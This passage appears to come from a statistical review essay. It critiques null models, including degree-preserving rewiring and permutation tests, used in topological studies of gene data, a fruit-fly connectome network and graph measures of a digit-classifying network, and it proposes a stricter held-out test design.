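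The loops were significant against 20 shuffled versions in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue, and in all 12 for immune tissue and a second set of lung data. Some of the reported p-values are below 0.01. Counting alone can't produce values that low from 20 shuffles, so they must rest on a further assumption or calculation. The consistency across layers and tissues is still hard to attribute to chance.

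The second null model joined each gene to its nearest neighbours, typically 12, and rewired this graph while keeping every gene's degree. None of the 24 tests was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops are real but fragile, because they depend on which genes are neighbours.

That conclusion is almost unavoidable, since a loop in a point cloud is made of neighbourhoods. Rewiring destroys those neighbourhoods and can also create many new loops. For example, 100 points in a ring, each joined to the two nearest points on either side, form one loop when all triangles are filled in. After rewiring, each point still has four links, but there are only four or five triangles on average, which leaves about 96 loops.

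If we measure distance in steps along the links, the ring's loop appears at 1 and disappears at 17, a lifetime of 16. No loop in the rewired graph lasts more than a few steps, but each lasts at least one, so their lifetimes add up to more than 90. A perfect ring would therefore fail a test based on total lifetime and easily pass one based on the longest lifetime. Kendiukhov may have measured distances in the rewired graphs differently, but the example shows that 0 out of 24 doesn't rule out a real ring.

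Rewiring may be too strict, but it also answers a different question, and the answer depends on the measurement. A better test for a ring would keep small neighbourhoods intact and scramble the connections between them. Other null models keep the large-scale pattern instead. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) adds one that preserves the architecture of 18 cell classes, because ordinary rewiring had destroyed the connectome's communities. This model can test the finer wiring, but a large loop through several classes might survive in every scrambled version.

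Kendiukhov also tried comparing each result with the highest threshold from any of the null models. About 27 of the 141 hypotheses passed their main comparison, and fewer than 15 also passed this stricter one. The stricter rule protects against choosing a null model because it favours the result, but one unsuitable null model can make the rule reject a real effect.

### An advantage that disappeared

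In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) tested whether a fruit fly's visual wiring helps an artificial network learn. The networks had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, and had to tell which way an edge was moving. The table shows the comparison graph's value minus the real wiring's value after five training steps. Positive numbers favour the real wiring, because its supposed advantages were lower error and lower activity.

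| Starting weights | Comparison graph | Difference in error | Difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the real wiring | Random | 0.1841 | 1.2056 |
| Random | Random | −0.0020 | 0.0323 |
| Random | Rewired, degrees kept | 0.0003 | −0.0106 |

The first comparison was unfair because both networks started with weights adapted to the real wiring. A fair start removed the real wiring's advantage in error. Dhiman attributes the loss of its advantage in activity to the rewired graph, but the fair start had already removed 97% of that advantage.

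The rewiring was also very light, at about 0.17 swaps per connection. At least two thirds of the connections stayed where they were, so the rewired networks should behave much like the original even if the wiring matters. Repeating the comparison with five rewired graphs and three random seeds gave similar results but doesn't fix this problem.

The networks may not have learned anything yet, either. Each target is the sine and cosine of an angle. If the error is averaged over these two numbers, as is standard, a network that always outputs zero would have an error of 0.5, and both networks had errors of about 0.52. The experiment shows convincingly that the original advantage came from the starting weights, but it provides little evidence about whether the fly's wiring would help a fully trained network.

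### Rewiring a source-target graph

For Huntsman's graphs with three hidden layers, keeping every neuron's degrees has a simple consequence. A neuron in the middle layer with i incoming and o outgoing arcs lies on i × o two-step routes between the first and third hidden layers. The degrees therefore fix P, the total number of these routes. With k neurons per layer and 2k arcs between neighbouring layers, the earlier formula becomes

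χ = P − R − k − 1

where R is the number of pairs that the routes connect. Rewiring can change only R. A significantly high χ then means that the routes connect fewer different pairs than the degrees would lead us to expect, and counting R would give exactly the same p-value.

The nine-neuron graph with the arc b1c2 is small enough that we can check every graph with the same degrees. There are five ways to arrange the arcs between layers a and b and five between b and c, so there are 25 graphs, each with five routes. In eight of them, two routes join the same pair of neurons, so χ = 1. In the other 17, χ = 0. The real graph has χ = 1, so p = 8/25 = 0.32, and its overlapping routes are not unusual.

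With k = 64, the comparison can give a much clearer result. The arrangement of 32 separate blocks described earlier gives every neuron two arcs to each neighbouring hidden layer and has χ = 63. Random rewiring leaves only about two extra routes on average, so χ is typically about −63.

De Clerck and colleagues warn against relying on z-scores, which measure distance from the average in standard deviations, when the values don't follow a bell curve. The number of extra routes is one example, because it can't fall below zero. If it follows a Poisson distribution with an average of two, a graph with five extra routes has a z-score of 2.1. Assuming a bell curve would give a one-sided p-value of 0.017, but the true probability of five or more extra routes is 0.053.

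Huntsman writes that fixing the numbers of neurons and arcs rules out "any coarse graph structure" as the source of what the maps show, but the degrees can still vary between pixels and classes and can have a large effect on χ. Suppose eight neurons in each hidden layer have eight arcs to each neighbouring hidden layer, and nearly all the others have one. By a rough estimate, a randomly rewired graph with these degrees has about 80 extra routes, compared with about two when the arcs are spread evenly.

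Reporting P and R separately would therefore help. A second null model could keep only the number of arcs between layers and require each neuron to have at least one arc in and one out. If χ is unusual compared with its values in these graphs, but not compared with its values in graphs with the same degrees, the highly connected neurons explain the difference. This might still be a useful finding about the network, but counting arcs would describe it more simply.

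In graphs with five hidden layers, the degrees don't determine the number of longer routes, so χ can vary in more ways. At any depth, rewiring a finished graph also doesn't account for how its arcs were selected. Neurons that respond to similar images could form blocks even in an untrained network, so passing a rewiring test wouldn't show that training produced the pattern.

### A full test of the digit maps

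Suppose the maps are claimed to contain information about digits that the network learned in training. A good test would start by splitting the test images in half. The first half is for choosing k, the tie-breaking rule and the measurement, and the second half stays unused until those choices are final.

The next step is to train ten networks from different random seeds and save their starting weights, so that each trained network has an untrained partner for comparison. The number of networks matters more than the number of graphs, because even thousands of graphs from one network are evidence about only one training run.

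All 20 networks should process the same batches of images, with the images grouped by true digit. With about 500 held-out images per digit, batches of 50 give ten maps per digit and about 1.6 million graphs in total. This is manageable because P and R both come from multiplying two 64-by-64 tables.

For each network, a simple classifier then predicts the digit of each held-out map by finding the most similar average map from the first half, which gives one accuracy per network. If untrained networks already score close to 100% on the first half, the batches are too large to show an improvement and should be smaller.

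The test measures the average difference in accuracy between the trained networks and their untrained partners. If training has no effect, the two members of each pair are interchangeable. Ten pairs can be swapped in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. With four pairs, it would be 1/16, or 0.063, however large the difference was. Repeating the test with shuffled weights instead of untrained ones would show whether the spread of the weights is enough to explain the difference.

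This test uses one number per network, so it needs no correction for the 784 pixels. Testing each pixel separately to find which ones changed does need a correction, because about 39 of the 784 would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance even if none had changed. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 784, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00006. No pixel could pass that threshold, because ten pairs can't produce a two-sided p-value below about 0.002.

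A better method divides each pixel's average change by its standard error and records the largest absolute ratio across pixels for each of the 1,024 swaps. A pixel passes if its absolute ratio in the original data exceeds 95% of these maxima. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5% and accounts for neighbouring pixels tending to change together. Maps for several digits should share one set of maxima. Pixels that are dark in every image should be left out because tie-breaking determines their graphs.

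A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the pixels that pass. De Clerck and colleagues suggest this for large numbers of tests. With ten pairs and a rate of 5%, pixels can pass the standard procedure only if at least 31 of them reach the smallest possible p-value. Rewiring the graphs would then show whether the neurons' degrees are enough to explain χ at the pixels that pass.
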